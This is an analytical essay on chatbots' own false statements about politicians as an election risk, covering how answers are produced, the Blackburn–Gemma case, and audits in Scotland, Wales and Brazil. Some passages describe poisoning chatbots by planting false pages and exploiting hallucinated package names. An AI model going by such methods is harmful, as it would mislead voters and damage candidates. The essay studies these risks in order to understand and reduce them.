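# Chatbots' own errors about politicians as an election risk

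## How a chatbot answers a question about a candidate

Voters now ask political questions of AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which answer in ordinary language. Sometimes the answer includes an unprompted error, which is a false statement about a candidate or office-holder that the user did not try to get. Whether such errors are an election risk separate from the deliberate use of AI to deceive voters depends first on how chatbots produce their answers.

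Voters ask chatbots questions much like "Who is running for governor in my state, and what have they done?" Robert Siebelink, a Californian, faced 61 candidates for governor in the 2026 primary, according to a New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *‘Who should I vote for?’* He uploaded the ballot to Claude, asked which candidates fitted his values, and filled it out in less than half an hour. A chatbot answers a question like this in several stages, and a wrong fact can enter at most of them.

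### Training data and the knowledge cutoff

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece by estimating which piece is likely to come next. To train the model, a company feeds it an enormous quantity of text and adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions improve. The finished model has no stored documents to consult. Its answers about a governor come from patterns it learned from text about that governor, mixed with patterns from text about other politicians.

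Companies disclose the make-up of this text only in outline. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under the EU's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). The sources include Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages; material that OpenAI's own crawler gathered between about March 2013 and May 2026; government sites; and text that OpenAI generated with earlier models. OpenAI built its crawler to skip paywalled pages and sites whose owners refuse it. This could matter a good deal in a state race, where a paywalled newspaper may be the only outlet to have covered a minor candidate. OpenAI also gets some material from partners, which it does not name in the summary.

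A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain nothing. OpenAI's developer page for *GPT-6 Astra* lists the cutoff as 30 April 2026. In practice the date is inexact, because OpenAI collected some of the training data as late as August, though those data may not describe that month's events. Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state, ran for the Republican nomination for governor in the state's May primary and lost. A model with an April cutoff that answers from training alone may well list him as a candidate in October, because he was one when people wrote the pages it learned from.

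The same gap can affect much more famous politicians. Anthropic's published instructions for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, told the model that Donald Trump was the current president. The programmer Simon Willison explains in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026) that without that line, the model would deny that he was president, because its training data ended too early and included Trump's false claim to have won in 2020. Anthropic dropped the line for the next version, whose training data ended later.

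### Web search

The usual remedy for an old cutoff is web search, in which the chatbot fetches current pages and bases its answer on them. The model first writes a search request instead of an answer. Other software runs the search and adds the results to the text the model is continuing.

Chatbots do not search the web for every question. ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, and users can also start a search themselves. Anthropic tested how often its models search, using more than 600 prompts about the US midterms, some of them simple requests for the candidates' names. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 searched in 92% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 95%. The remaining 8% and 5% of prompts got answers from training alone. These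 figures do not measure whether the answers were correct.

ChatGPT typically rewrites a user's question into one or more targeted queries when it uses an outside search provider, and it may send more after the first results come back. For the sample question, ChatGPT has to add a state. It can estimate the state from the user's internet address, though a virtual private network may make that estimate wrong. It can also use saved memories if the user has switched them on.

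A model that has no location for the voter may guess one. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on questions that lacked a needed detail. When the models answered anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, and only 27 of the 471 answers stated what the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing. A voter who asks about the governor's race would quickly notice candidates from the wrong state, but the same error is easier to miss in a race for county commission or school board.

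The chatbot then chooses which pages to use. OpenAI ranks results by several factors that it does not specify, and it asks site owners who want to appear to allow its search crawler. Much of the material about candidates comes from Wikipedia. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries, found that Wikipedia was the most heavily used source when researchers asked who was running. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and its lists of candidates may lag behind official filings. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the New York Times that election tools should ideally draw on a curated and verified database instead of the open web. Velez also expects the current approach to favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Some campaign strategists have responded by publishing more material online in formats that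 chatbots handle well, such as bullet points.

The model then writes a summary of the pages. It can make mistakes even if every page is correct, because it composes new sentences and may wrongly combine facts. A link beside a sentence shows the reader where to check, but the linked page may not support the sentence. OpenAI warns that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

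### Standing instructions, banners and filters

Before the user's question, the model receives a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places at the start of every conversation in its app. The 9 November 2026 version in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) covers questions about who a candidate is or where the candidate stands. Claude should describe the person's background, positions, words and actions, favourable or not, without volunteering arguments for or against. If it answers a question about current office-holders without a search, it should give its latest information, note that this may be outdated, and point to web search. Instructions like these can change the tone of an answer and add a warning, but they supply hardly any facts about a particular race, so the model still depends on its training and any search results.

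Outsiders can read only part of these instructions. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published text applies to some chats with web search turned off, and the company does not publish the versions used when search is on. The instructions in force for a question about a current race are therefore probably unpublished. Willison got Claude to describe separate blocks of rules for search and citations, which fits Anthropic's account, though a model's description of its own instructions can be wrong.

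When a user of Claude.ai asks about registration, polling places, election dates or ballot information, the app displays a banner with a link to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter-information service. The banner is separate from the model's answer, so the link remains correct even when the answer is wrong. It may help with the first half of the sample question, but it offers little on what the candidates have done. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes a similar arrangement, with outside partners for voting logistics and vote counts. Companies also run automated filters, but Anthropic describes its own as a way to detect violations of its usage rules, such as deceptive campaigns, and a sincere question about a governor does not break those rules.

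### Hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent statement that a model makes without support from its training data or its sources. Many people use the word more loosely, for anything false a chatbot says. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies it to plausible but incorrect statements that a model makes instead of admitting uncertainty.

The narrower sense of "hallucination" follows *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests that separates hallucination from factuality. Its "extrinsic" tests compare a model's output with the training data. An "intrinsic" hallucination, in the usual sense, contradicts a source given to the model, such as a page from a search. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes an older definition, in which "extrinsic" meant only that nobody could verify the statement from the given source.

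A chatbot is hallucinating if it credits a candidate with a term in the state senate that no document mentions. Other false answers do have support, as when a chatbot lists Raffensperger as still in the race or repeats a false claim from a website. These misinform the voter just as badly. Outside testers can usually establish that a statement is false, but they often can't tell whether it was hallucinated, because only the company can search the training data.

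A chatbot's tone doesn't help readers much in judging whether its answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. The models hedged more often when they were wrong than when they were right (24.7% against 11.1%), but four in ten unhedged answers were still wrong. Those error rates apply to that test's questions and don't measure how often chatbots are wrong about candidates.

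### The app, the developer interface and repeated runs

Companies offer their models mainly through consumer apps and through developer interfaces (APIs), which let other software query the model. The same question can get different answers from the two. Anthropic's app instructions do not apply to its API. OpenAI's API documentation lists web search as a tool the model supports, but a developer has to include it. So the sample question, sent through an API with nothing added, may reach a model with no location, no current web pages and no reminder that its information about office-holders may be out of date.

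This matters because researchers like the API, which is much faster for sending thousands of questions. Most studies of chatbots' health advice use it, according to *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026). But people who use chatbots don't encounter the API, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between the API and the app in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026 they sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both. They switched web search off or, where that was not possible, told the model not to use it. Answers through the API were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate, and all seven systems did worse in the app. They then tried to reproduce the app's behaviour by adding publicly circulating system prompts to the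 API. The average gap in accuracy, regardless of direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Other settings did not explain the gap either.

These numbers may not carry over to elections, because Wang and colleagues used standard test questions and could not confirm that both routes led to exactly the same version of each model. With search on, the app might well do better than a bare API on questions about a current race. On a test of factual knowledge, the seven systems ranked nearly the same by both routes, which is more reassuring for anyone who compares chatbots.

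Answers to the same question can also vary when the chatbot produces them in the same way. A model usually picks each next piece of text partly at random from the likely options, and a new search may return different pages. In the apps that Wang and colleagues tested, two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time.

A chatbot can give similar answers to the same question while citing mostly different pages. Pu and colleagues put 50 health questions to GPT-5.4 with search on, three times each through the app and three times each through the API. When two answers to a question came from the same route, only 17 to 18% of all the pages they cited appeared in both. When one came from the app and the other from the API, the overlap fell to 10.9%. The medical concepts mentioned overlapped by roughly 60% in every comparison. If the same pattern holds for election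 questions, two neighbours who ask about the same governor would read fairly similar accounts based on mostly different pages. Companies also update models without announcing it, so a test from June may not describe the product that voters use in October.

### AI summaries above search results

Siebelink chose to consult a chatbot, but many people read AI-written answers without choosing to, because Google places a summary called an AI Overview above its ordinary search results. Someone who searches for "Arizona governor candidates" may read the summary before any website. States United notes that 60% of US adults say they read such summaries.

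Google also decides which searches get a summary. Around 2 February 2026, in the middle of the study, it began answering the researchers' election questions with only a list of links. The summaries returned on some later days and then disappeared again. Spot checks suggested that searches on other topics kept their summaries throughout. Showing only links removes the risk that the model will state something false, but it also removes any help in judging which links to trust. When the researchers asked Google's AI why the summaries had disappeared, it mentioned accuracy and revenue, but a model's account of its maker's motives is weak evidence.

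### From deepfakes to ordinary answers

In 2023, when researchers ran the first audits of chatbots on election questions, public worry about AI and elections centred on deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people) and propaganda. By the US midterms of November 2026, chatbots' ordinary answers had become a concern as well. Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026) described the company's plans to counter misinformation and noted that voters were turning to chatbots for information. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* listed candidates' policy positions among the subjects on which a wrong answer could be serious. In May 2026, the Office of Rep. Lawler's *Joint Letter to AI Companies on Election* (2026) argued that as AI tools displace search engines, the companies behind them take on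 duties closer to those of a broadcaster or publisher than to those of a software maker.

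## A model's own error and deliberate misuse

Deliberate misuse means using a model to make or spread content that the user knows is false or deceptive, such as a deepfake. When a chatbot makes an error of its own, such as a wrong answer about a governor, there is usually no one trying to deceive the voter. The voter wanted the truth, and the company would rather have supplied it. The voter may be unable to tell error from misuse, because the same sentence can appear on the screen in both cases.

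### Three conditions

A chatbot's statement is an unprompted error if it meets three conditions:

- *Falsity*: it makes a factual claim about a politician, and the claim is false at the time of the answer.
- *Good faith*: the user did not want a falsehood.
- *No engineering*: nobody arranged for the model to give a false answer.

Counting only false statements as unprompted errors makes the category checkable. Otherwise, it could include anything a chatbot said that a candidate's supporters disliked, such as unflattering truths, predictions and advice on how to vote. The time of the answer matters because facts about candidates change. Raffensperger, for example, stopped being a candidate when he lost his primary.

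If the category didn't require good faith, it would include anything people ask a model to make up. A campaign worker who requests a fake news story about an opponent and a novelist who requests a scandal about a real senator both get false sentences about a politician. The campaign worker is misusing the model and the novelist probably isn't, but neither output is an error, since both people got what they asked for. A playful request can still produce an error. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) reproduce a biography of one of them that ChatGPT wrote in the style of a pirate. It gave the wrong birthplace, which wasn't part of the joke. The same mistake in a limerick about a governor would be an unprompted error.

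The engineering condition excludes falsehoods that someone arranged for a chatbot to repeat. If a campaign seeds the web with a false story so that chatbots will repeat it, a sincere voter still gets a false answer, but the campaign is responsible, and making the model more accurate in general may not help much. "Arranged" covers people who know the claim is false and people who don't care whether it is true, because presenting a claim as fact without caring about its truth is also deceptive. It does not cover honest mistakes, such as a local newspaper misprinting a candidate's age, even if a chatbot repeats them.

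A test question should count as asked in good faith if a voter who wanted the truth might ask it in the same words and the tester does nothing to push the model towards a falsehood. The answer then shows roughly what such a voter would have been told. A literal reading of good faith would exclude most of the evidence about chatbots and elections, because researchers who ask a chatbot who is running for governor already know the answer, and some may be hoping for a mistake.

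### Other ways of drawing the line

Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction based on how people use the chatbot. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, they separate "misinformation by default", meaning factual errors in answers to election questions, from "propaganda as a service", meaning the use of a chatbot to produce disinformation. They tested Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini in ten languages on the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. One error they found was ChatGPT's statement that voting in EU elections is not compulsory in any member state.

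These phrases match error and misuse fairly well, but Stanusch and colleagues later blur the two. They treat both as gaps in moderation and recommend the same remedy, a layer on top of the model that blocks the answer. One of their headings reads "disinformation by default" instead of "misinformation by default", and one sentence seems to attribute both problems to malicious actors. "By default" is also broader than error, because it covers any falsehood that an ordinary user receives, wherever it came from. A chatbot that repeats a planted smear to an honest voter is giving misinformation by default, even though somebody engineered that answer.

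The AI Risk Repository, a database maintained by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, classes a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal and unintentional if the outcome is unexpected (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024). The March 2026 version draws 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents. Of the risks with enough detail to classify, 35% were intentional, 35% unintentional and 30% unclear or mixed. The two most common combinations of actor, intent and timing were intentional human action after a system's release (18%), which looks a lot like misuse, and unintentional action by an AI system after release (14%), which looks a lot like error. These shares reflect how often the documents describe each kind of risk, not how often it occurs.

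Expectation is an awkward test for chatbots, though, because companies expect their models to produce some falsehoods. Read literally, the repository's wording would make many hallucinations intentional. Slattery and colleagues clearly don't mean that, since they file accidental falsehoods under "misinformation" and disinformation campaigns under "malicious actors". The engineering condition avoids this problem because it depends on what someone was trying to bring about. A company that releases a model knowing some answers will be wrong may deserve blame for doing so, but it wasn't trying to produce the wrong answers.

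*Astra* (2026), another risk taxonomy, contrasts state-sponsored disinformation with a healthcare bot that misinforms people because of poor data. In its examples, the end user is responsible when someone intends harm, and the AI system is responsible when the design is at fault. Neither example fits a person who plants a false page and never opens the chatbot.

Wachter and colleagues propose a category that overlaps with all of these. "Careless speech" is text that a model produces in reply to a factual prompt, that sounds authoritative, and that has at least one of these defects: a false or invented fact, missing context, reliance on a single viewpoint, no sign of uncertainty, or references that don't support the text. An answer about a governor could therefore be careless even if every sentence in it were true. A false answer with a clear warning attached might not count as careless speech,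 but it would still be an unprompted error.

Wachter and colleagues worry most about subtle mistakes that only an expert would notice and whose harm builds up over years. They leave libel, which immediately harms one person, to existing law. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined "bullshit" as speech that aims to convince and is indifferent to truth. Wachter and colleagues decline to use the term for models' output because companies build their models with some concern for truth.

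The narrower category is easier to apply to elections because a tester can check a candidate's party or voting record against a reference answer, whereas partisans will keep disagreeing about whether an answer left out vital context. However, the category excludes misleading answers made up of true sentences.

### The Blackburn case

On 29 October 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, questioned Google executive Markham Erickson at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing. She told him that Gemma, a family of language models that Google releases for developers to build on, had generated a false story in which the conservative activist Robby Starbuck was accused of child rape and Blackburn publicly defended him. Erickson replied that hallucinations were a known issue and that Google was working hard to mitigate them.

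The next day Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about another false story. When someone asked Gemma "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", it answered that during her 1987 campaign for the Tennessee state senate, a state trooper alleged that she had pressured him to obtain prescription drugs and that their relationship involved non-consensual acts. Gemma included links to news articles, but according to Blackburn, they led to error pages and unrelated articles, the trooper does not exist, and nobody has ever made such an accusation. The year was also wrong, since the campaign took place in 1998.

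Blackburn called the answer defamation and part of a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures". She asked Google whether the story came from training data, later tuning or the way the model ran, and what it had done to find and remove political bias.

Before it replied, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its web-based workspace for building AI apps, but kept the model available to developers through the API. It explained the decision in a statement posted on X that Friday night, according to a news report reprinted in Senator Blackburn's office's *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025). Google said it had seen reports of people who were not developers asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, and that it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool. Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator* quotes the company as saying it removed the model to "prevent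 this confusion".

Karan Bhatia, Google's vice-president for government affairs, gave the written reply. Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* reports that he called the hallucinations a technical problem that affects people across the political spectrum, and suggested that anyone could confirm this by putting a different name in the question. He wrote that problems arise when consumers use small open models that are "not designed to be factual assistants", and "when users enter a misleading premise".

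Blackburn (2025) rejected this in a second letter on 19 November. Gemini, Google's main consumer model, did not invent an allegation when asked the same question, and she took this as proof that the harm came from Google's choices, not the technology. She also pointed out that removing Gemma from AI Studio did not affect the hundreds of other applications that developers had already built it into.

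The fullest defence of Google came from Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. In *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI*, Castro accepts that the accusation was false but traces it to the smallest version of Gemma 3, which has one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). None of the larger or older Gemma models gave that answer. When the question named Democratic senators instead, the small model gave nearly identical responses.

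The answer was false, and there is no sign that anyone engineered it. It is less clear whether the question was asked in good faith, because Blackburn does not identify in her letters who asked it or why. She learned of the answer just after a hearing about Gemma's fabrications, so the person who asked may well have been testing the model. But a voter who had heard a rumour could ask the same question in the same words, which is enough to count the answer as an unprompted error.

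Google's point about intended use doesn't change this classification, but it limits what the case shows about elections, because few voters look up a senator in a developers' workspace. Blackburn's reply about other applications would matter more if many of them answered political questions, but neither side says how many do. Castro thinks developers mostly build things like product chatbots and customer service assistants, which don't need political knowledge.

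### Does a leading question make the user a cause?

Bhatia's phrase "misleading premise" implies that whoever typed the question partly caused the error. A leading question contains or suggests a false claim, and the Blackburn question arguably suggests one, since people seldom ask whether a senator has faced a rape accusation unless they have heard something. Linguists have a stricter test. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) separates direct questions, which ask whether a claim is true, from loaded questions, which take a false claim for granted. For example, asking how old the king of France is assumes that France has a king, and answering with any age confirms the mistake. The Blackburn question is direct by this test. It leaves open whether anyone accused her, and "no" is a complete answer, so it is hard to see what the misleading premise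 was.

Wachter and colleagues give an example of a loaded question. In December 2023, someone asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot why Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, was indicted, though he never had been. The chatbot mixed up facts about Johnson and Donald Trump, invented a scandal, and linked to a Financial Times article about the two men's recent troubles.

The user is arguably a cause even in the Blackburn case. Nobody would have seen the trooper story if someone hadn't put a senator's name and the word "rape" in the same sentence. A very small model with few reliable facts about Blackburn has to rely mostly on the wording of the question. Castro's experiment seems to support this. If the accusation stays the same when the senator changes, it presumably comes from the question and not from anything the model learned about Blackburn.

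But Castro's experiment held both the question and the model constant. Gemini and the larger Gemma models did not produce the accusation when given the same question, so the wording was not enough to cause the falsehood. The model also matters when questions are loaded. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, found that GPT-4o rejected 84% of false premises about German politicians, while the much smaller Mistral-7B rejected only 2%. The details of Gemma's answer are also evidence against blaming the user. The question did not mention a trooper, prescription drugs or a 1987 campaign, and it included no links, so the user supplied at most the topic.

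Blaming the user would also excuse a model's errors in the situation where they could do the most damage. A voter who wants to check an ugly rumour has to mention it, and would then be held responsible for the model's false answer.

Loaded questions are harder to classify because the user supplies the falsehood. Someone who sincerely asks why prosecutors indicted Johnson already believes that they did, so Bing's answer confirmed the belief rather than creating it. That may make the harm smaller, although the answer added an invented scandal and the name of a respected newspaper. The user contributed to the falsehood, but good faith depends on whether the user wanted it. If the question was sincere, Bing's answer was an unprompted error. This category excludes answers to a user who wanted the falsehood, such as someone who kept rephrasing the question in the hope of getting an embarrassing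 screenshot until the model produced one.

A confused voter and a provocateur may type the same question, so nobody can tell a user's purpose from the question alone. When the purpose is unknown, it seems fairest to treat the question as sincere if a confused voter could plausibly ask it. Audits should report leading questions separately, because a high error rate on them is little evidence of the error rate on neutral ones.

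### Error, bias and recommendation

Blackburn's charge of bias needs different evidence from her charge of falsehood. One answer and a reliable record are enough to establish an error, but bias is a pattern across answers, so showing it requires a comparison, such as asking the same question about similar politicians from different parties. Bhatia proposed that kind of comparison, and Castro's result is evidence against the idea that this particular model singled out conservatives. It is only weak evidence about how Google's systems treat conservatives in general, because it comes from asking one small model one question, and Castro does not say how many Democratic senators the comparison covered.

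Blackburn wrote that the effect is the same whether the bias is intentional or comes from skewed training data. That is largely true for the politician concerned, but the cause changes how the false answers are classified. If training data led a model to invent more scandals about conservatives than about others, the false answers would be unprompted errors. If someone at a company had tuned the model to smear conservatives, the false answers would be deliberate misuse by the company. Slattery and colleagues make the same distinction, counting bias as intentional when people program it in and as unintentional when a system develops it from incomplete data.

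A company can also tune its model towards a political view without wanting it to produce anything false. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to sound sceptical of taxes, and the chatbot then credits a left-wing candidate with a tax plan that the candidate never proposed. The false claim is an unintended by-product of the slant. Something similar, presumably also unintended, happened with images. Stanusch and colleagues recall that after Google tuned Gemini to show diverse people, the model produced a black, female-looking figure in response to requests for a pope or a Nazi officer.

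By-products like these are still unprompted errors, though the company has less excuse for them than for random ones. They would count as engineered if the company had set out to discredit the candidate without caring whether the claims were true. Outsiders can rarely tell which is the case, because companies reveal little about how they tune their models.

A slanted chatbot could mention every scandal of one candidate and every achievement of the other without saying anything false. Some of this would count as careless speech, because it is incomplete or relies on one-sided sources, but such slant is not an unprompted error.

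A bare recommendation such as "Vote for the incumbent" is not an error, because it is neither true nor false, however improper it may be for a chatbot to give such advice. It need not be biased either, since a chatbot might recommend candidates of every party to users with different values. But the reasons given for a recommendation can be false. When Siebelink asked Claude which candidates fitted his values, a useful answer had to rest on claims about what those candidates stood for. If a chatbot recommends someone for supporting a policy that the candidate in fact opposes, the claim about the policy is an unprompted error, and it may affect how the user votes.

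### Planted pages, satire and borrowed errors

*From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) lists data-poisoning attacks on chatbots among the developments making election misuse worse. In a simple version, someone publishes false pages, hoping they will get into a model's training data or search results. This is a borderline case because, as with an ordinary error, the voter asks a sincere question, the model works as usual, and the company doesn't mean to mislead. It still belongs with deliberate misuse because whoever published the pages intended the false answer.

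Most false web pages are not planted in this sense. People lied about politicians to human readers long before chatbots existed, and many of those lies are in models' training data. Claude's training data, for example, includes Trump's false claim that he won the 2020 election, which he made to voters. When a model repeats such a lie, the answer is the model's own error, because the liar meant to deceive people and did not arrange the model's answer.

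Oddly, two identical pages can therefore be classified differently, depending on whether their authors had people or chatbots in mind. Campaign strategists who format their material for chatbots have both in mind. If the material is accurate, this is neither error nor misuse. If it includes a deliberate lie, the campaign has arranged for chatbots to repeat that lie, even if it hopes people will read the page too.

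An audit can't detect any of these intentions. Auditors can record that an answer was false and which pages the chatbot cited, so the error rate they report will include any planted falsehoods that the chatbot repeated. To separate those from the chatbot's own errors, they would have to investigate who published the pages and why.

Sometimes people plant false material to exploit an error that a model already makes. Wachter and colleagues describe an example from software, where models repeatedly invented the same code package, which allowed attackers to upload malicious code under that name. In politics, someone could notice that a chatbot keeps citing a non-existent article about a senator, and then write the article. The chatbot's answers from before the article appeared would be unprompted errors, while answers that drew on it would be the result of misuse.

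Satire repeated as fact is easier to classify as a model's own error. Wachter and colleagues note that training data include jokes and creative writing alongside factual text. If a comedy site reports that a governor has outlawed umbrellas and a chatbot repeats this to a voter as news, the claim is false, the voter wanted the truth, and the comedian was not trying to fool anyone. The chatbot has lost the context that told human readers it was a joke. It would be deliberate misuse if the site's owner wanted chatbots to repeat its false stories and used a "satire" label in small print as cover.

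A politician's opponent may also find a chatbot's unprompted error and spread it knowing it is false. The European Union's policy definitions, which Wachter and colleagues quote, describe misinformation as false or misleading content that people share without harmful intent, and disinformation as such content that people spread to deceive or to secure political or economic gain. The same false statement can therefore be misinformation when the chatbot produces it and disinformation once the opponent deliberately misuses it.

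It is harder to say how much of the harm each act caused than to label the two acts. The model's error saved the opponent from having to invent a story, but perhaps only one voter would have read it if the opponent hadn't repeated it. A false answer can also spread without any dishonesty. Blackburn's letters and the news coverage probably brought the trooper story to far more people than Gemma did, though they included the correction.

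## Kinds of false statement about politicians

A dishonest opponent could make far more use of an invented bribery charge than of a mistake about a governor's birthplace, but a simple count of chatbots' unprompted errors would give the two equal weight. Sorting errors by what they get wrong about the politician helps show who is harmed. Most documented cases involve invented misconduct, people wrongly listed as candidates, candidates placed in the wrong contest, false claims about who may stand or appear on the ballot, wrong positions or quotations, or candidates missing from the answer.

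Two European non-profits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, found several of these kinds of error in an early audit in 2023. They asked Microsoft's Bing Chat (now Copilot) about the Swiss federal election and the state elections in Hesse and Bavaria. About a third of its answers contained factual errors, including wrong election dates, outdated candidates and made-up controversies about real candidates. The two groups called the errors a "systemic problem", according to Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, and also complained of evasive answers. Microsoft has since replaced the underlying models, but tests in 2026 found the same kinds of error in newer products.

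### Invented misconduct

The clearest figures come from *Electoral Hallucinations*, a report by the British think tank Demos on the Scottish Parliament election of 7 May 2026. On 27 March, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and Replika 75 questions each about three real constituencies. Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on the social network X, and Replika is a chatbot designed more for companionship than for information.

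Factual errors appeared in 34.1% of all the answers. Demos' examples include a chatbot making up an expenses scandal on one occasion and a nepotism scandal on another, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*. If those were the only two invented scandals among about 375 answers, they account for very little of the 34.1%, which also includes wrong election dates and false advice that voters needed to bring identification.

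Robinson's newsletter article, *A Scottish Post*, reports that 25.3% of the answers were partly accurate but contained errors, 8.75% were entirely inaccurate, and 55.6% were entirely accurate. In the remaining 10% or so, the service presumably gave no usable information.

Error rates varied widely by service. Replika made errors in 56.4% of its answers, ChatGPT in 46.2%, Gemini in 21.8% and Grok in 8.97%. Robinson gives no figure for AI Overviews, but the overall rate of 34.1% implies about 37% if each service gave a similar number of answers. A single day's test in three constituencies can't establish a lasting ranking. But it is hard to blame all the errors on Replika, because ChatGPT, a far more obvious place to look up a candidate, did nearly as badly.

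The chatbots invented the scandals in reply to a question that Robinson paraphrases as "What scandals surround a candidate?" If the researchers used similar words, the question assumed there were scandals, so the answers are weak evidence that chatbots invent scandals when someone asks only who is standing.

An invented scandal mainly harms the politician it names. Senator Blackburn had the staff and public platform to answer Gemma's story about her, but a constituency candidate may never learn of the accusation. A voter who tries to check it may find nothing either way, because hardly anyone has written about the candidate. A false story is also more believable if it resembles true ones. British newspapers exposed many improper expenses claims by members of Parliament in 2009, so a Scottish voter would have little reason to find another one implausible.

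Other false statements about misconduct are based on real events. One of the services in the Demos test said a fraud investigation into the Scottish National Party was still under way against people the authorities had already cleared. This kind of error may be more damaging than a pure invention, because a voter who looked it up would find years of genuine news coverage, much of it from before they were cleared, and might take it as confirmation.

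A chatbot can also wrongly clear a politician. Ekō, an international corporate accountability group, tested ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Meta AI before Brazil's October 2026 elections. Between 24 June and 1 July, its researchers created three profiles of Brazilian voters with different political leanings and put the same 25 questions to all four chatbots. *Alucinação eleitoral* (2026), an editorial about the study in the newspaper Diário da Região, quotes Meta AI's answer that former president Jair Bolsonaro was not in prison and had no final conviction. Brazil's Supreme Court had convicted him in September 2025 over an attempted coup.

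That answer harms voters who care about the conviction, and possibly the rivals of Bolsonaro's son Flávio, who was running for president, but it does not harm Bolsonaro himself. Meta AI made a different error about Flávio. Asked about his relationship with the banker Daniel Vorcaro, it answered that a congressional inquiry into organised crime had "confirmed the payments". The inquiry had closed months before the relationship became public, so it could not have confirmed them. The false official finding would make claims that were reported in the press and disputed look settled.

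One of these errors favoured the Bolsonaro family and the other hurt it, so together they don't suggest that Meta AI leaned to one side. They may also make chatbots in Brazil look worse than they are, because Ekō asked about popular conspiracy theories about the electoral process as well as basic voting rules, and questions about conspiracy theories are more likely to draw out falsehoods. Lopes (2026), in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo*, adds that the newspaper Correio Braziliense ran its own test and found differences between the platforms. A month later, The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) reported that chatbots mostly got the facts of the election right but still cast doubt on Brazil's voting machines.

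### People who are not candidates

Chatbots sometimes list candidates who are not standing. In the Demos test, one service invented a candidate. Perhaps more often, the person is real but has lost a primary, retired or died. For example, one model's outdated list for Georgia included Raffensperger, who had been defeated.

BBC Wales found several such cases shortly before the election to the Senedd (the Welsh parliament), which took place on the same day as Scotland's. Its journalists posed as fictional voters and asked chatbots whom to vote for, who the local candidates were and how the voting system worked. CARE (2026), a Christian campaign group, names ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude, Gemini and Grok in its account of the test, and Robinson adds Meta AI.

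The chatbots named people who were not on the ballot and left out actual candidates. Gemini suggested a member of the Senedd who had died in 2025. Claude wrongly said that Rhun ap Iorwerth had stepped down as leader of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. However, according to CARE, all the chatbots described the new electoral system accurately. Neither account gives an error rate, and the examples don't show how often Welsh voters would have encountered such errors.

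In Wales the new system probably limited the damage from a wrong name, because voters chose a party's list or an independent and could not pick individuals from a list. Someone who went to the polling station hoping to support the dead politician would still have found the party on the ballot. In a contest between individuals, the voter would have had to choose again on the spot. The false report about ap Iorwerth could do wider harm, since people across Wales may support a party because of its leader. A voter who believed it might have decided against Plaid candidates who had nothing to do with the error.

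Chatbots sometimes list a candidate that isn't a person. ITS Rio, a Brazilian technology institute, repeatedly asks AI systems "Who should I vote for?" and related questions. In the March 2026 round of its *Boca de IA* (2026), the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek listed "Frente pela Vida", a social organisation, as a candidate for president. A Brazilian voter would probably spot this error sooner than a plausible invented name in a contest they know little about, such as a council race. The harder-to-spot errors mainly harm the voter and the real candidates, who have to compete for attention with somebody who isn't running.

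### Candidates in the wrong contest

A chatbot can also name a real candidate but get the office or district wrong. The Washington Post found this error in a much larger test, published on 24 October 2026, ten days before the US midterms. The newspaper asked six chatbots for guides to the races and candidates on a voter's ballot, and examined about 3,000 of the guides.

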